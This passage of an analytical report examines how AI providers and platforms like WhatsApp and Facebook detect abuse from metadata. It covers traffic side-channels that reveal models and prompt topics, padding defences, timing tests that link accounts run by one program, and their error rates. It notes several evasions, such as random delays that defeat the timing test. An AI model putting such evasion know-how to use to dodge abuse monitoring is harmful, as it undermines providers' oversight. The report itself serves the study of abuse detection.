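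Their classifier used only packet sizes, directions and timing, and identified which of the 10 models had answered with about 96% accuracy on prompts it had not seen before. Sorting the users' prompts into six categories was harder. Classifiers trained separately for each model were 67.4% accurate using the response traffic (the abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 16.7% for chance. They most often confused code generation with mathematics, since both tend to produce long answers in several steps.

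Accuracy usually fell when conditions changed, sometimes by a lot, but stayed well above chance:

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy before | Change | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 93.2% | Prompts reworded | 69.5% |
| Model | 93.2% | Different randomness settings | 75.0–88.8% |
| Model | 98.5% | 20 candidate models instead of 5 | 92.2% |
| Team task | 83.0% | Agents coordinate in a different way | 52.0% |
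| Team task | 84.3–85.9% | One agent visible instead of up to four | 66.5–78.0% |

None of these changes was an attempt to evade a misuse detector. The rewording kept the meaning of the prompts and still led to a 24-point drop. The drop from 83% to 52% came from switching between a team with a central planner and a team whose members talk directly to one another, and a developer might make that switch for ordinary reasons. A provider that trained a detector on last month's attackers would have to expect similar drops even if the attackers were not trying to hide.

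One of the benchmark's six prompt categories was "adversarial requests", so it comes close to testing for misuse. If the paper numbers its categories in the order it lists them, the classifier caught 71% of adversarial requests, and 66% of the requests it labelled adversarial were correctly labelled. Because one request in six was adversarial, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 0.1% if only one request in 10,000 were adversarial. The adversarial category also contains 10,000 recordings but only ten prompts, so the experiment shows little about the range of things a malicious customer might ask.

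### From the network to the provider's logs

Since these attacks became public, some providers have made them harder. Microsoft reports that OpenAI and later Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, began adding a random string of variable length to each streamed message, and that Mistral introduced something similar. In one test on Azure, this padding lowered the attack's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o mini, and batching worked considerably better on most of the other models tested. Injecting dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or consider the remaining risk from padded traffic too small to matter in practice for now. Some other providers declined to make changes.

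Padding and batching protect users from people watching the network, but they don't affect what the provider can record. The provider's server counts the tokens as the model generates them, and pads or bundles the messages before sending them. Its logs still hold the exact token count and times of each request and the account behind it, so the provider can still make inferences from sizes and timing after it fixes the leak.

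The provider has better data than the eavesdropper in most respects. Its data has no network noise, it knows which model is answering, and it can follow an account for months. But an ordinary usage record stores only totals, while the strongest results above depend on sequences. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the total volume of the response identified the prompt category 37% of the time, compared with 67% for the full set of response features.

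A provider that logged the length and timing of every token would come close to storing the text, since Weiss and colleagues reconstructed sentences from such a sequence. If it had promised to keep no content, it could hardly keep that log in good faith.

The eavesdropper's task is also narrower than the provider's. The Whisper Leak classifiers were built to detect one question that the researchers had chosen in advance, and every example in the benchmark belonged to one of six categories. A provider has to look for fraud, malware, weapons and any other misuse among customers who ask about everything. It would need examples of each kind of misuse, and new ones as models and users' habits changed. Some of its targets would also learn from being banned, whereas the eavesdropper's targets had no such reason to adapt.

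### Token counts in real conversations

Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, used 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations, which comes closer to the provider's position. Chen mainly studies routers, programs that read each prompt and send it to a cheap or an expensive model. As a baseline, Chen also measured how well the number of tokens in a message separates sensitive topics from ordinary ones.

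Length separated harassing messages from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.78, and sexual messages with an AUC of 0.75. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen target message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is easy to overrate because, unlike the AUPRC, it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores for harassing and ordinary messages followed bell curves of equal width, a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages would catch only about 11% of harassing ones.

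The labels also call for caution, because they came from OpenAI's moderation software and Chen did not check them by hand. They mark topic and tone rather than misuse, so a love scene in a novel can count as sexual content. Public collections also contain many copies of the same prompts. Of the harassing requests that Chen set aside for the final test, 61% repeated a prompt from the earlier data. The AUC figures above count each prompt once, which avoids the worst of this problem.

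Chen then tested what a user's history reveals. Chen counted how many of each user's first 20 requests the router sent to the expensive model. This count separated people who often asked medical questions from people who never did, with an AUC of 0.71. Token counts alone gave 0.54 for the same users, barely better than chance. Nearly all the information here came from the router's choice, which is a derived signal. These figures are exploratory because the medical labels failed Chen's quality check.

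The results suggest how fast evidence builds up in practice. If each routing choice had depended only on the topic of the request, the AUC should have reached 0.83 after 20 requests and 0.90 after 50, but it reached 0.71 and 0.74. This is probably because users differ in their habits whatever they ask about, so requests from the same user are not independent evidence.

### Detectors built for misuse

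No public study seems to have tested account and usage records alone against confirmed cases of misuse at a commercial AI provider. Lee (2026) reports in *Inference-Layer Security* that no public labelled dataset of such misuse exists, and gives plausible reasons. Publishing one would reveal how much abuse had got through, create legal risk and show attackers what the provider looks for.

Lee simulated the data. The simulator generates each user session from its causes, so an account in a bot farm gets regular timing and shares devices with the farm's other accounts. About 98% of the sessions are benign. A detector based on decision trees reached an AUPRC of 0.993 when Lee scored it against the true labels. This score mainly shows that the detector could recover the simulator's rules. The detector also didn't rely purely on metadata, since the session features Lee describes include the number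 of refusals and how unlikely the text was according to a language model.

Lee also scored the same detector against the kind of labels a safety team would have, which arrive late and contain mistakes. The AUPRC fell to 0.313. Many of the detector's correct flags now counted as errors because the imagined team had never discovered those cases. A real provider has only labels of this kind, so if its detector scored 0.313, it could not easily tell whether the detector or the labels were poor.

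Khilar's timing study uses real machines and addresses a narrower question, whether one program is driving a group of accounts. Suppose eight copies of a program share forty accounts. Each account switches between busy and idle, but the number of busy accounts stays close to eight, because a copy that finishes on one account soon starts on another. With forty independent customers, the total would vary much more. Khilar divides the variance of the total by the sum of the variances of the individual accounts. This ratio is about 1 for independent customers and about 0.2 for eight copies that are each busy 80% of the time and pick accounts at random.

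Khilar tested this and three related statistics on a server running a small open model, with simulated customers and 12 groups of accounts, some benign and some sharing a program. Khilar finalized the code before each run. The code classified all 12 groups correctly in a quiet run and 11 of 12 when the server was overloaded. Across the project, 52 of the 68 predictions Khilar recorded in advance came true, and the paper also reports those that failed.

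Khilar also tried an active version of the test. For each request, the server secretly chooses at random, with even odds, whether to hold back the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the next request on a different account tends to arrive late after delayed answers but not after undelayed ones, the same program is probably using both accounts. Because the server chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. The test linked several kinds of account pool and gave no strong false signal in 50 groups of simulated human users. It slowed answers by 76 milliseconds on average, and Khilar recommends it only for accounts already under suspicion. The test fails against programs that wait a few seconds at random between requests.

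Neither version can detect every shared operation. Khilar proves that some arrangements of accounts, such as giving each copy of the program its own account, produce exactly the same timing as legitimate automated jobs.

Other work on distillation requires processing the text of queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), for example, converts queries into numerical representations of their meaning and checks whether a batch differs from past benign traffic. The detector worked across 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones.

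Companies that rent out computers rather than access to a model may have no prompts or token counts to examine, but they can measure how hard the chips are working and how much power they draw. Chen cites work that used such readings from graphics processors to identify harmful prompts. The work studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so the hardware's activity depends partly on the text. These readings are metadata, but like token lengths they can carry information about what the text says. Detection based on them would also face the same base rates, and the company would still need examples of harmful jobs to learn from.

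## What messaging and social platforms achieve without reading messages

No AI provider seems to have published a test of account metadata against confirmed misuse, but messaging and social platforms have used metadata to ban accounts for years. WhatsApp is the clearest case because it uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company can still see some content, such as profile photos, but it has to catch most abuse from how accounts behave and what recipients report.

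WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company detects bulk and automated messaging without reading messages. The company's terms forbid both regardless of content, so the pattern of activity is itself a violation.

### From registration to the first complaint

WhatsApp starts looking for abuse when someone registers. Every account needs a phone number, and WhatsApp checks that the person controls the number by sending it a one-time code. One SIM card is usually easy to buy, but thousands are harder to get, and some countries require identification to buy one. WhatsApp also sees the IP address and the mobile carrier. Its software checks whether a similar phone number has recently been involved in abuse, and whether the same computer network has a history of suspicious accounts. It bans some accounts before they can send a message.

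Once an account is active, WhatsApp can measure how often it sends messages. If an account tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds five minutes after registering, WhatsApp considers abuse almost certain and bans it automatically. It does the same to an account that quickly tries to create dozens of groups. WhatsApp also normally shows a notice at the top of a chat while the other person is typing. A spammer's program may fail to imitate this, so an account that keeps sending messages without ever appearing to type is suspicious.

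A new account that messages dozens of people who haven't saved its number could belong to a spammer, or to someone telling friends about a new number. WhatsApp then checks how suspicious the account's registration was. It considers hundreds of factors, many of which would be weak evidence alone.

The last stage relies on reports from other users. When someone receives a first message from an unknown number, WhatsApp offers buttons to report or block the sender. Software sorts the reports by the sender's apparent motive, such as selling a product or spreading misinformation. WhatsApp also considers how the reporter and the reported person are connected, because banning anyone with enough reports would let a group remove an opponent by reporting that person together. It gives more weight to a report about a stranger's first message, and if the reported person did not start the conversation,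 it checks whether the reporting is coordinated.

In the three months before the paper came out, WhatsApp banned over two million accounts a month, when it had 1.5 billion monthly users. Roughly 20% of the bans happened at registration, and over 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user report. That 75% partly reflects the bans at registration, since nobody can report an account that has never sent a message. Without those accounts, the share with no recent report is still about 69% (55 of every 80).

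### What the newer figures count

The most detailed recent figures come from India, where regulations require WhatsApp to publish a monthly report. The reports cover all accounts that WhatsApp acted against for breaking Indian law or its own terms, not just those sending bulk messages. WhatsApp treats an account as Indian if its phone number starts with +91.

| Month | Accounts banned in India | Banned before any user report | Share |
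|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 9,781,000 | 1,424,000 | 15% |
| June 2025 | about 9.8 million | about 1.98 million | 20% |
| April 2026 | 5,470,958 | about 1.35 million | 25% |
| October 2026 | 4,429,500 | 1,052,700 | 24% |

The monthly figures come from Onmanorama (2025), NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June*, Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026) and Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026).

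These shares are far below the 75% of 2019, but the two measures differ. The 2019 measure was global and counted only recent reports, so an account with one old complaint would count as unreported under it but not under the Indian measure. Still, roughly three quarters or more of the Indian bans in these months came after at least one user had complained. WhatsApp could use those complaints, though they may not have decided every case.

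Commsrisk's *WhatsApp Banned 92 Million Indian Accounts Last Year* (2025) reports that Indian bans rose from 28 million in 2022 to 76 million in 2023 and 92 million in 2024, while bans without any user feedback stayed between one and two million a month. Most of the growth therefore came from accounts that users had complained about. The numbers are more consistent with a system that still relies heavily on feedback from recipients than with Republic World's conclusion, based on the April 2026 report, that proactive enforcement now has a central role.

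WhatsApp's figure for scam centres is much narrower. The company removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scammers worldwide in the first half of 2025, according to the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* (2025). It banned more accounts than that in India alone in February, so the figure must cover only accounts it could tie to scam operations. Dawn (2025) quotes Clair Deevy, a WhatsApp director, as saying that the company disabled the accounts before the criminal groups could use them. If so, no victims could have reported them, and WhatsApp probably relied on registration data or links to accounts it already knew about.

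A larger figure of 10.9 million scam-centre accounts for the whole of 2025 excludes WhatsApp. ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026) shows that those accounts were on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta, which owns all three services, can read ordinary posts.

WhatsApp still checks accounts by their behaviour. On 3 August 2026 it blocked a number of users for a review. The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026) reproduces the notice they saw, in which WhatsApp said it was checking their "account activity and device info". Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that mistakes can occur, but did not say what had triggered the reviews.

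### SynchroTrap: accounts that act together

WhatsApp's paper gives examples of signals but no measured error rates. Facebook's researchers have published more about their methods, although Facebook can read much of what its users post. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which looks for large groups of accounts that do the same things at about the same time. In one example, 450 accounts uploaded photos promoting diet pills over a week, switching among a small set of IP addresses. The uploads of 450 randomly chosen ordinary users were much more spread out.

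SynchroTrap reduces each action to three facts: which account acted, when, and one thing an attacker would find hard to vary. This third fact is the IP address for photo uploads and logins, and the page being liked for a campaign that sells "likes". Two actions by different accounts match if they share the third fact and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

The system then measures how similar two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week. If one account performed a actions, the other performed b, and m of them match, then

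similarity = m / (a + b − m)

For example, if two accounts upload 10 and 12 photos from the same address and 8 uploads match, their similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. An account needs to resemble only one member to join, so a chain of links can put two accounts in the same group even if they have nothing in common. To limit mistakes, Facebook discarded groups below a cut-off of 200 accounts, which its security team chose because nearly all the members of larger groups turned out to be malicious.

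In August 2013 the system found 1,156 campaigns:

| Activity | What the accounts had in common | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | The page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | The account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing Facebook apps | The app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
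| Logging in | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

For the three activities where Facebook already had other detectors to compare with, 76% to 98% of these accounts were new discoveries. The older detectors mostly looked for sudden changes in one account's activity, so they would miss an account that did little by itself.

The precision figures come from security staff who inspected random samples. Cao and colleagues do not give the sample sizes, but some may have been small. The paper sorts the reviewed accounts from the app campaigns by origin: 42.9% had been taken over through malware, 28.6% were fake, 21.4% were obtained by tricking their owners, and 7.1% had other origins. These percentages match 6, 4, 3 and 1 accounts out of 14. If staff reviewed only 14 accounts, the true precision could be as low as 81% even with a perfect score. The 99.7% figure for Instagram is more reliable because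 it requires a sample of nearly 300 or more.

The same breakdown suggests that most of the accounts in the app campaigns had been hijacked from real people. Facebook generally gave detected accounts a test, such as a CAPTCHA, and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the group. This was gentler on the owners, but SynchroTrap caught 5% to 15% of the accounts again, depending on the activity, after either the attacker or the owner had passed the test.

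Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap limits how much an attacker can do even with unlimited accounts, because too many accounts acting on one target would eventually overlap. The upper bound they prove is far too loose to help, since it allows about 10⁴⁹ accounts per target in their example of a week divided into hours. The practical limit is cost, because attackers rent machines for a limited time and sell likes or followers by a deadline, which makes spreading the work out less profitable.

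### Deep Entity Classification: the company an account keeps

SynchroTrap works only when a large group of accounts acts together. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that judges accounts one at a time, mostly by what they are connected to. This is harder to evade, because a spammer can decide how many friend requests to send but cannot easily control how many their friends send to other people.

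The system starts from one account and collects the things connected to it, such as friends, groups, devices and IP addresses, and then the things connected to those. To limit computation, it uses at most 50 neighbours for each calculation, chosen at random if there are more. It summarises what it finds as averages, percentiles and similar statistics, which produces more than 20,000 features for each account. One feature could be the average age of the user's friends' accounts, and another the number of accounts registered from the same IP address.

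The researchers deliberately left out the account's own features. When they tried a spam detector that used whether a user had posted a link as a feature, it relied on that feature so heavily that it flagged almost everyone who posted links. Spammers could also evade the detector by putting the link inside a picture. The neighbours' features are not all pure metadata, since they include whether a group post contains a link.

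Training has two steps because reliable labels take a lot of work to produce. First, a neural network learns from more than 30 million accounts with labels that took less work, which were right 90% to 95% of the time when staff checked a sample. The network condenses the 20,000 features into 32 numbers. A second model, built from decision trees, then learns from those numbers and from 240,000 accounts that staff labelled by hand.

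The researchers tested the system on accounts that had already passed Facebook's checks at registration and login. At 95% precision, it caught 50% of the abusive accounts. A more conventional model that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any setting. This comparison matters for AI providers because their usage records mainly describe what each account does by itself.

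The 50% figure is too optimistic for live use, because half of the accounts in the test set were abusive. At those settings the system would wrongly flag about 2.6% of honest accounts. About 5.2% of Facebook accounts were abusive before the system acted, so only about half of its flags would be right. In live use its precision stayed above 97% for a month, so Facebook presumably set a stricter threshold and accepted lower recall. The estimated share of abusive accounts fell from 5.2% to 3.8%, so the system removed about 27% of the abusive accounts that other defences had missed.

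Xu and colleagues also report 98% recall at 95% precision on a random sample of all accounts, but this includes the easy cases that other systems had already caught. They saw no sign of attackers adapting during the month, whereas attackers had previously adapted to new detectors within hours. The system's main weakness is that accounts with few connections give it little data.

### Where the labels come from

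On both platforms, the labels that mark accounts as abusive in a classifier's training data depend partly on content. WhatsApp trains its models on accounts it has previously banned, some of them after reports that included messages. Facebook's easy-to-collect labels come from user reports, known attacks and simple rules. Some of the rules concern behaviour, such as sending friend requests too quickly, but others flag users who share links to known phishing sites or whose posts Facebook has repeatedly deleted as spam.

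Reports about some accounts can therefore help WhatsApp ban others whose messages nobody has seen. If recipients report a few hundred scam accounts, and WhatsApp learns that they registered from one network with similar phone numbers, it can ban thousands of similar accounts at registration. Each of those bans will count as made without a user report. WhatsApp describes this as an advantage because, if it used to catch a type of account after 50 messages, a model trained on those cases can catch the next ones much sooner. But the record does not show that the system would work if the reports stopped.

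The labels also pass past mistakes on to the model. WhatsApp writes that its models predict whether a user is "likely to be banned in the future", which is different from whether the user is abusive. If victims of a scam rarely report it, the scammers' accounts will be labelled as ordinary users in the training data, and the model will learn to classify similar accounts as ordinary. If WhatsApp wrongly bans honest people and nobody corrects the record, the model will learn to flag accounts like theirs.

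An AI provider that keeps no text for some customers could train a detector on the customers whose text it may review, then apply it to the others. But customers with zero data retention are typically approved businesses, whose normal traffic may look quite unlike that of the people in the training data. The provider would also struggle to check whether the detector still worked on them.

### Why ban totals don't measure recall

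Ban counts leave out the abusive accounts that a platform missed. WhatsApp's monthly bans in India fell by more than half between June 2025 and October 2026. This could mean less abuse, that WhatsApp missed more of it, or that scammers needed fewer replacement accounts. Bans are also counted by account rather than by person, so one persistent spammer can add hundreds.

A platform can remove a large number of abusive accounts and still have many left. According to slides by Xu and colleagues, Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, but estimated that about 5% of its monthly active users were abusive accounts.

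To make that kind of estimate, a platform has to examine accounts that no detector has flagged. In the Deep Entity Classification study, staff labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users every day. The results still depend on the reviewers. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

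WhatsApp could also pick accounts at random, but its reviewers could not read the messages to check whether an unreported account was running a scam. An AI provider that doesn't store text has the same problem. Facebook leaves some flagged accounts alone for a while to see whether they go on to commit abuse. It avoids this for some kinds of abuse because of the harm that could follow, and an AI provider would have even stronger reasons not to try it on someone it suspected of building malware.

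### What carries over to AI services

Some of these methods should transfer well to AI services. Opening AI accounts in bulk poses the same practical problems as opening WhatsApp accounts in bulk, and coordinated accounts leave similar traces on both kinds of service. Cao and colleagues expected their approach to work for email and online shopping too. Many of the other methods, however, depend on features that AI services lack.

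| Signal on the platform | Closest equivalent for an AI provider | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Similar phone numbers | Shared payment cards, similar email addresses | Well |
| A network with a history of abuse | The same | Fairly well, but honest customers share cloud networks |
| Many accounts acting at once | The same | Fairly well, but honest programs also run on schedules |
| Very fast activity from a new account | The same | Poorly for an API, better for a chat app |
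| Missing typing indicator | None for an API | Not at all |
| Features of friends and groups | Features of accounts with the same card or device | Partly |
| Reports and blocks by recipients | Complaints from outside victims | Poorly, and usually late |

Automation is the main reason usage signals work differently for AI services than for messaging platforms. WhatsApp can ban an account for behaving like a program, but an API is meant to be used by programs. A hundred requests in 15 seconds might come from a retailer sorting its morning emails. Network addresses are also harder to interpret. Many of the addresses in the SynchroTrap campaigns belonged to hosting companies and cloud services such as Amazon's. People seldom browse Facebook from a data centre, but company software often connects to an API from one. A chat app is closer to WhatsApp, so a script that never pauses would stand out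 more there.

SynchroTrap's cut-off of 200 accounts would miss a fraud team with 30 accounts, but not the largest distillation campaigns. A provider could lower the cut-off, but would then flag more small companies whose accounts run the same job every hour.

The lack of a recipient who can complain is harder to work around. On WhatsApp, recipients' complaints trigger bans and supply labels for the next classifier. Someone who receives a scam message on another service probably doesn't know whether an AI model wrote it, or which one.

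Companies can recover some of this evidence by cooperating. AI Magazine's *Why is Meta Deleting 6.8 Million WhatsApp Scam Accounts?* (2025) reports that Meta worked with OpenAI against scammers who used AI-written messages to make first contact with victims. A messaging platform can share what it learns from users' scam reports with the AI provider, which can then look for the accounts behind the scam. This helps most with misuse that reaches the public, since someone who uses a model to plan a break-in may leave no messages for anyone to report.

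Messaging platforms can also ask a recipient for help. According to ThaiCERT, when a conversation with a new contact fits a common scam pattern, Facebook's Messenger can ask the user to share recent messages for an AI system to check. The user, a likely victim, then decides whether to share them. An AI provider that notices a suspicious pattern can usually ask only the customer it suspects.

Finally, abuse was much more common on Facebook than in the earlier example of a million AI accounts with 100 offenders. Judging by its live figures, Deep Entity Classification caught about 27% of the remaining abusive accounts and wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of honest ones. With the same error rates, a detector for those million AI accounts would catch 27 of the 100 offenders and wrongly flag up to about 460 honest customers. Precision could therefore fall from 97% on Facebook to about 6%.

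## What online services say metadata is good for

WhatsApp and Facebook have described in unusual detail how they catch abusive accounts. To learn what other services do, Pfefferkorn surveyed people who run messaging, social media, email and similar services. She collected answers between April and June 2021 and published the results in 2022. For each of twelve kinds of abuse, she asked whether the service used metadata against it, and which of metadata, automated content scanning and user reports was most useful for detecting it.

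### Who answered

Pfefferkorn sent the survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations. Her analysis covers 13 respondents from 11 organisations, and she or her supervisor already had contacts at most of those 11. Ten respondents answered for large services, including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Instagram's messaging. Three answered for small ones: the discussion site MetaFilter, the open database Wikidata, and Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users. One of the ten answered for Yahoo! Groups, which had already closed, and had left the company that owned it more than 14 years earlier.

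Every respondent counts equally in the results, so the one person who runs Lobste.rs has as much weight as WhatsApp, which had about two billion users.

### What the services used metadata for

Nine of the 13 services surveyed used metadata against abuse, and nine scanned content automatically. Eight did both, so only one used metadata without automated scanning.

All nine services used the account name, the IP address and how often the account acted. Eight used the account's age, seven the email address, and five the user's social connections. Eight also used earlier abuse reports against the account. Pfefferkorn classed these reports as metadata, but they exist only because someone saw what the account was doing and complained, so an AI provider would have few of them.

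All nine services used metadata against spam and bots. Eight used it against phishing or malware, and eight against child sexual abuse imagery. Six used it against other sexual exploitation of children, such as grooming. Five each used it against harassment, misinformation and terrorism, and four against pornography. Two used it against hate speech and one against self-harm, but two services gave no clear answer for these two categories, so the more accurate figures are two of seven and one of seven.

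One respondent said their service had trained models on metadata, including whether staff had acted on similar data before, to pick out content for review. Another said that staff at Yahoo! Groups started from groups they had confirmed were sharing child abuse images, looked at which other groups the members belonged to, and recommended those for review. This respondent added that the abusive groups had different patterns of use from adult pornography groups. In both cases, the metadata only helped staff decide what to review.

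Lobste.rs used metadata to restrict new accounts without a review. Those up to 70 days old could not invite new users or post links to websites that nobody had linked to before. Rules like these make abuse harder for everyone with a new account, so the site does not need to identify who is abusive.

### Which technique came first

The table shows how many respondents ranked each technique as most useful. The first number covers all 13 respondents, and the number in brackets covers the nine whose services scanned content. The rows don't add up to 13 because some respondents refused to answer or said the question didn't apply.

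| Kind of abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 4 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Spam | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 (6) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Harassment | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 7 (5) | 2 (1) |
| Self-harm | 2 (2) | 0 (0) | 6 (5) | 2 (1) |

Across the twelve categories in the full sample, metadata's best result was a three-way tie for first place, for spam. Among the nine services that scanned content, metadata came first for bots by one vote. Content scanning led clearly for abuse imagery, although eight services also used metadata against such imagery.

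Some of these leads are unlikely to be due to chance. Scanning got seven of nine votes for abuse imagery, and user reports got seven of nine for harassment. If nine people chose among three techniques at random, a given technique would get seven or more votes less than 1% of the time. Metadata's three of seven votes for bots are much weaker evidence, because a given technique would get three or more votes by chance about 43% of the time.

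Metadata received the same number of votes in both samples in all twelve categories, which means that no respondent from a service that didn't scan content ranked metadata first for any kind of abuse. This could easily be a coincidence, because only four respondents came from such services and one of them refused to rank the techniques.

### Counting metadata on its own

Pfefferkorn concluded that techniques that don't depend on access to content are more useful than scanning for most kinds of abuse. In *Why encryption and online safety go hand-in-hand*, a 2021 Brookings article about a draft of the study, she made the stronger claim that providers prefer such techniques. The draft counted 14 services.

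This conclusion depends on counting user reports as content-oblivious. That makes sense for her question, which was whether end-to-end encryption would stop services from finding abuse. Recipients can still report messages on an encrypted service, and the service can still analyse its metadata. But an AI provider gets few such reports, so it needs to know how well metadata did by itself.

Across the twelve categories, respondents chose user reports 54 times, content scanning 28 times and metadata 16 times. User reports and metadata together received 71% of these 98 choices, but metadata alone received 16%.

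The result also varies by category. User reports and metadata together got more votes than content scanning in 11 of the 12 categories, all except abuse imagery. Metadata alone got more votes than scanning for bots (three to two) and misinformation (three to none). It tied with scanning for spam, harassment and hate speech, and got fewer votes in the other seven categories.

These totals cover only first choices. Respondents who chose user reports may have considered metadata the next best option, but the survey had no question about second choices, so it can't show how they would have ranked metadata against scanning.

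### How far to trust the answers

Pfefferkorn used "most useful" to mean that a technique finds a lot of abuse and makes few mistakes, but she did not define the term, so respondents may also have considered speed or cost. Nobody gave error rates. Respondents who chose metadata for detecting bots could have had a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts or one that wrongly flags 0.001%. Earlier calculations showed that nearly all of a detector's flags can be wrong at the higher rate, while most can be right at the lower one.

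The answers are also self-reported, and some may be personal opinions rather than the organisation's view. Most current employees who answered were directors or held similar posts, so they may have known less about everyday results than the staff who reviewed accounts. Pfefferkorn promised many respondents confidentiality, so other researchers can't check the data. She also warns that the sample leans towards large American services and does not represent online services in general.

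Confusion over terms may have affected the figures for abuse imagery. Two respondents brought up hash-matching systems when Pfefferkorn asked about metadata. If they meant those systems when they said they used metadata against abuse imagery, fewer than eight services used account or behavioural data for this purpose.

None of the services offered access to an AI model. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than a year.

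### Reviews of research on encrypted services

Two broader reviews covered moderation on encrypted services, but neither measured how well metadata works. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, compared five kinds of technique. It concluded that user reports and metadata analysis were the most likely to preserve the privacy that encryption promises, and called both "effective tools".

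The claim about privacy follows from how the techniques work, but the claim about effectiveness needs evidence. The review's main figure for metadata is WhatsApp's statement that it banned more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of child abuse imagery. The figure comes with no error rate. The methods behind the bans include software that examines unencrypted profile pictures, which count as metadata only because of where they appear. Kamara and colleagues themselves called for more research to measure effectiveness. They gave WhatsApp's label for messages that users have forwarded many times as an example of a weak signal, since such a message may simply be interesting.

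The review and the survey aren't fully independent, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two separate studies. WhatsApp took part in the survey, and Pfefferkorn commented on an earlier version of the review and later cited its conclusion next to her own.

Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, searched more than 5,000 papers and analysed 119 that proposed ways to moderate encrypted content. Excluding papers on devices that inspect network traffic, 33% relied mainly on user reports and 14% used metadata. These shares reflect what researchers chose to study and are weak evidence of what works.

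One main group of metadata papers tried to catch spam and phishing from the volume of messages or the presence of certain links. The other tried to find child abuse material from filenames. Two of the filename systems had a reported precision of 84% and 94% in their own tests, and a third had a reported accuracy of 97%. A filename often describes the file, so it has the same problem as a descriptive tool name. Precision would also be lower in a collection where abuse material was rarer than in the tests.

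Scheffler and Mayer excluded methods that judge users rather than content, such as reputation systems, so their review doesn't cover most of the account signals an AI provider has. They also excluded 155 papers on recognising malware from patterns in encrypted traffic. Those papers use metadata, but they concern malware that is already communicating over a network. A provider whose model helped write the malware would not see that traffic.

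The two authors knew of no quantitative research comparing how effective these systems are against different kinds of abuse on encrypted services. They called for studies of how accurate metadata and user reports are, which Pfefferkorn's survey does not show.

### Later surveys and reports

No later survey seems to have repeated Pfefferkorn's question about usefulness. Schwieter (2025) wrote in a policy brief, *Online Safety Regulation & Private Online Communications*, that metadata analysis was already widely adopted and could often balance safety and privacy better than weakening encryption. The brief drew on meetings of officials and outside experts. It mostly left aside child abuse imagery, for which Pfefferkorn's respondents most clearly preferred content scanning.

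The nearest later survey does include AI companies. It comes from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation and whose members include OpenAI, NVIDIA and Stability AI. According to the group's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 57 of its 60 members completed that year's survey, and 37 members used PhotoDNA, which matches images against known abuse material. The survey tracks which safety measures members have adopted, so it doesn't show whether those measures work.

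The same report describes a pilot that used metadata to look for abuse in livestreams. Software calculated a risk score from signals such as session characteristics and attempts to hide the user's identity, so that a safety team could look more closely. One company was testing it, and the evaluation was due to continue in 2026.

Members also share account information, web addresses and behavioural indicators through a programme called Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* credits Lantern with enabling action against 31,504 accounts in 2025. Like WhatsApp's ban totals, that figure doesn't show how many offenders escaped or how often companies acted against accounts by mistake.

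### Which AI misuses are similar

Pfefferkorn's categories come from services where people communicate with one another, so applying them to AI services requires inference. The table pairs some misuses of AI with the nearest category in her survey. The last column is a judgement based on her survey figures and on what an AI provider can see. She did not ask respondents about it.

| Misuse of an AI service | Nearest survey category | Services that used metadata against it (of 9) | Respondents who ranked metadata first (of 13) | Likely value of metadata to an AI provider |
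|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk fake accounts, relays, distillation campaigns | Bots | 9 | 3 | High |
| Writing spam in bulk | Spam | 9 | 3 | Moderate |
| Writing posts for an influence campaign | Misinformation | 5 | 3 | Moderate if it uses many accounts, otherwise low |
| Writing malware or a phishing page | Phishing or malware | 8 | 1 | Low |
| Generating child abuse imagery | Child sexual abuse imagery | 8 | 0 | Low |
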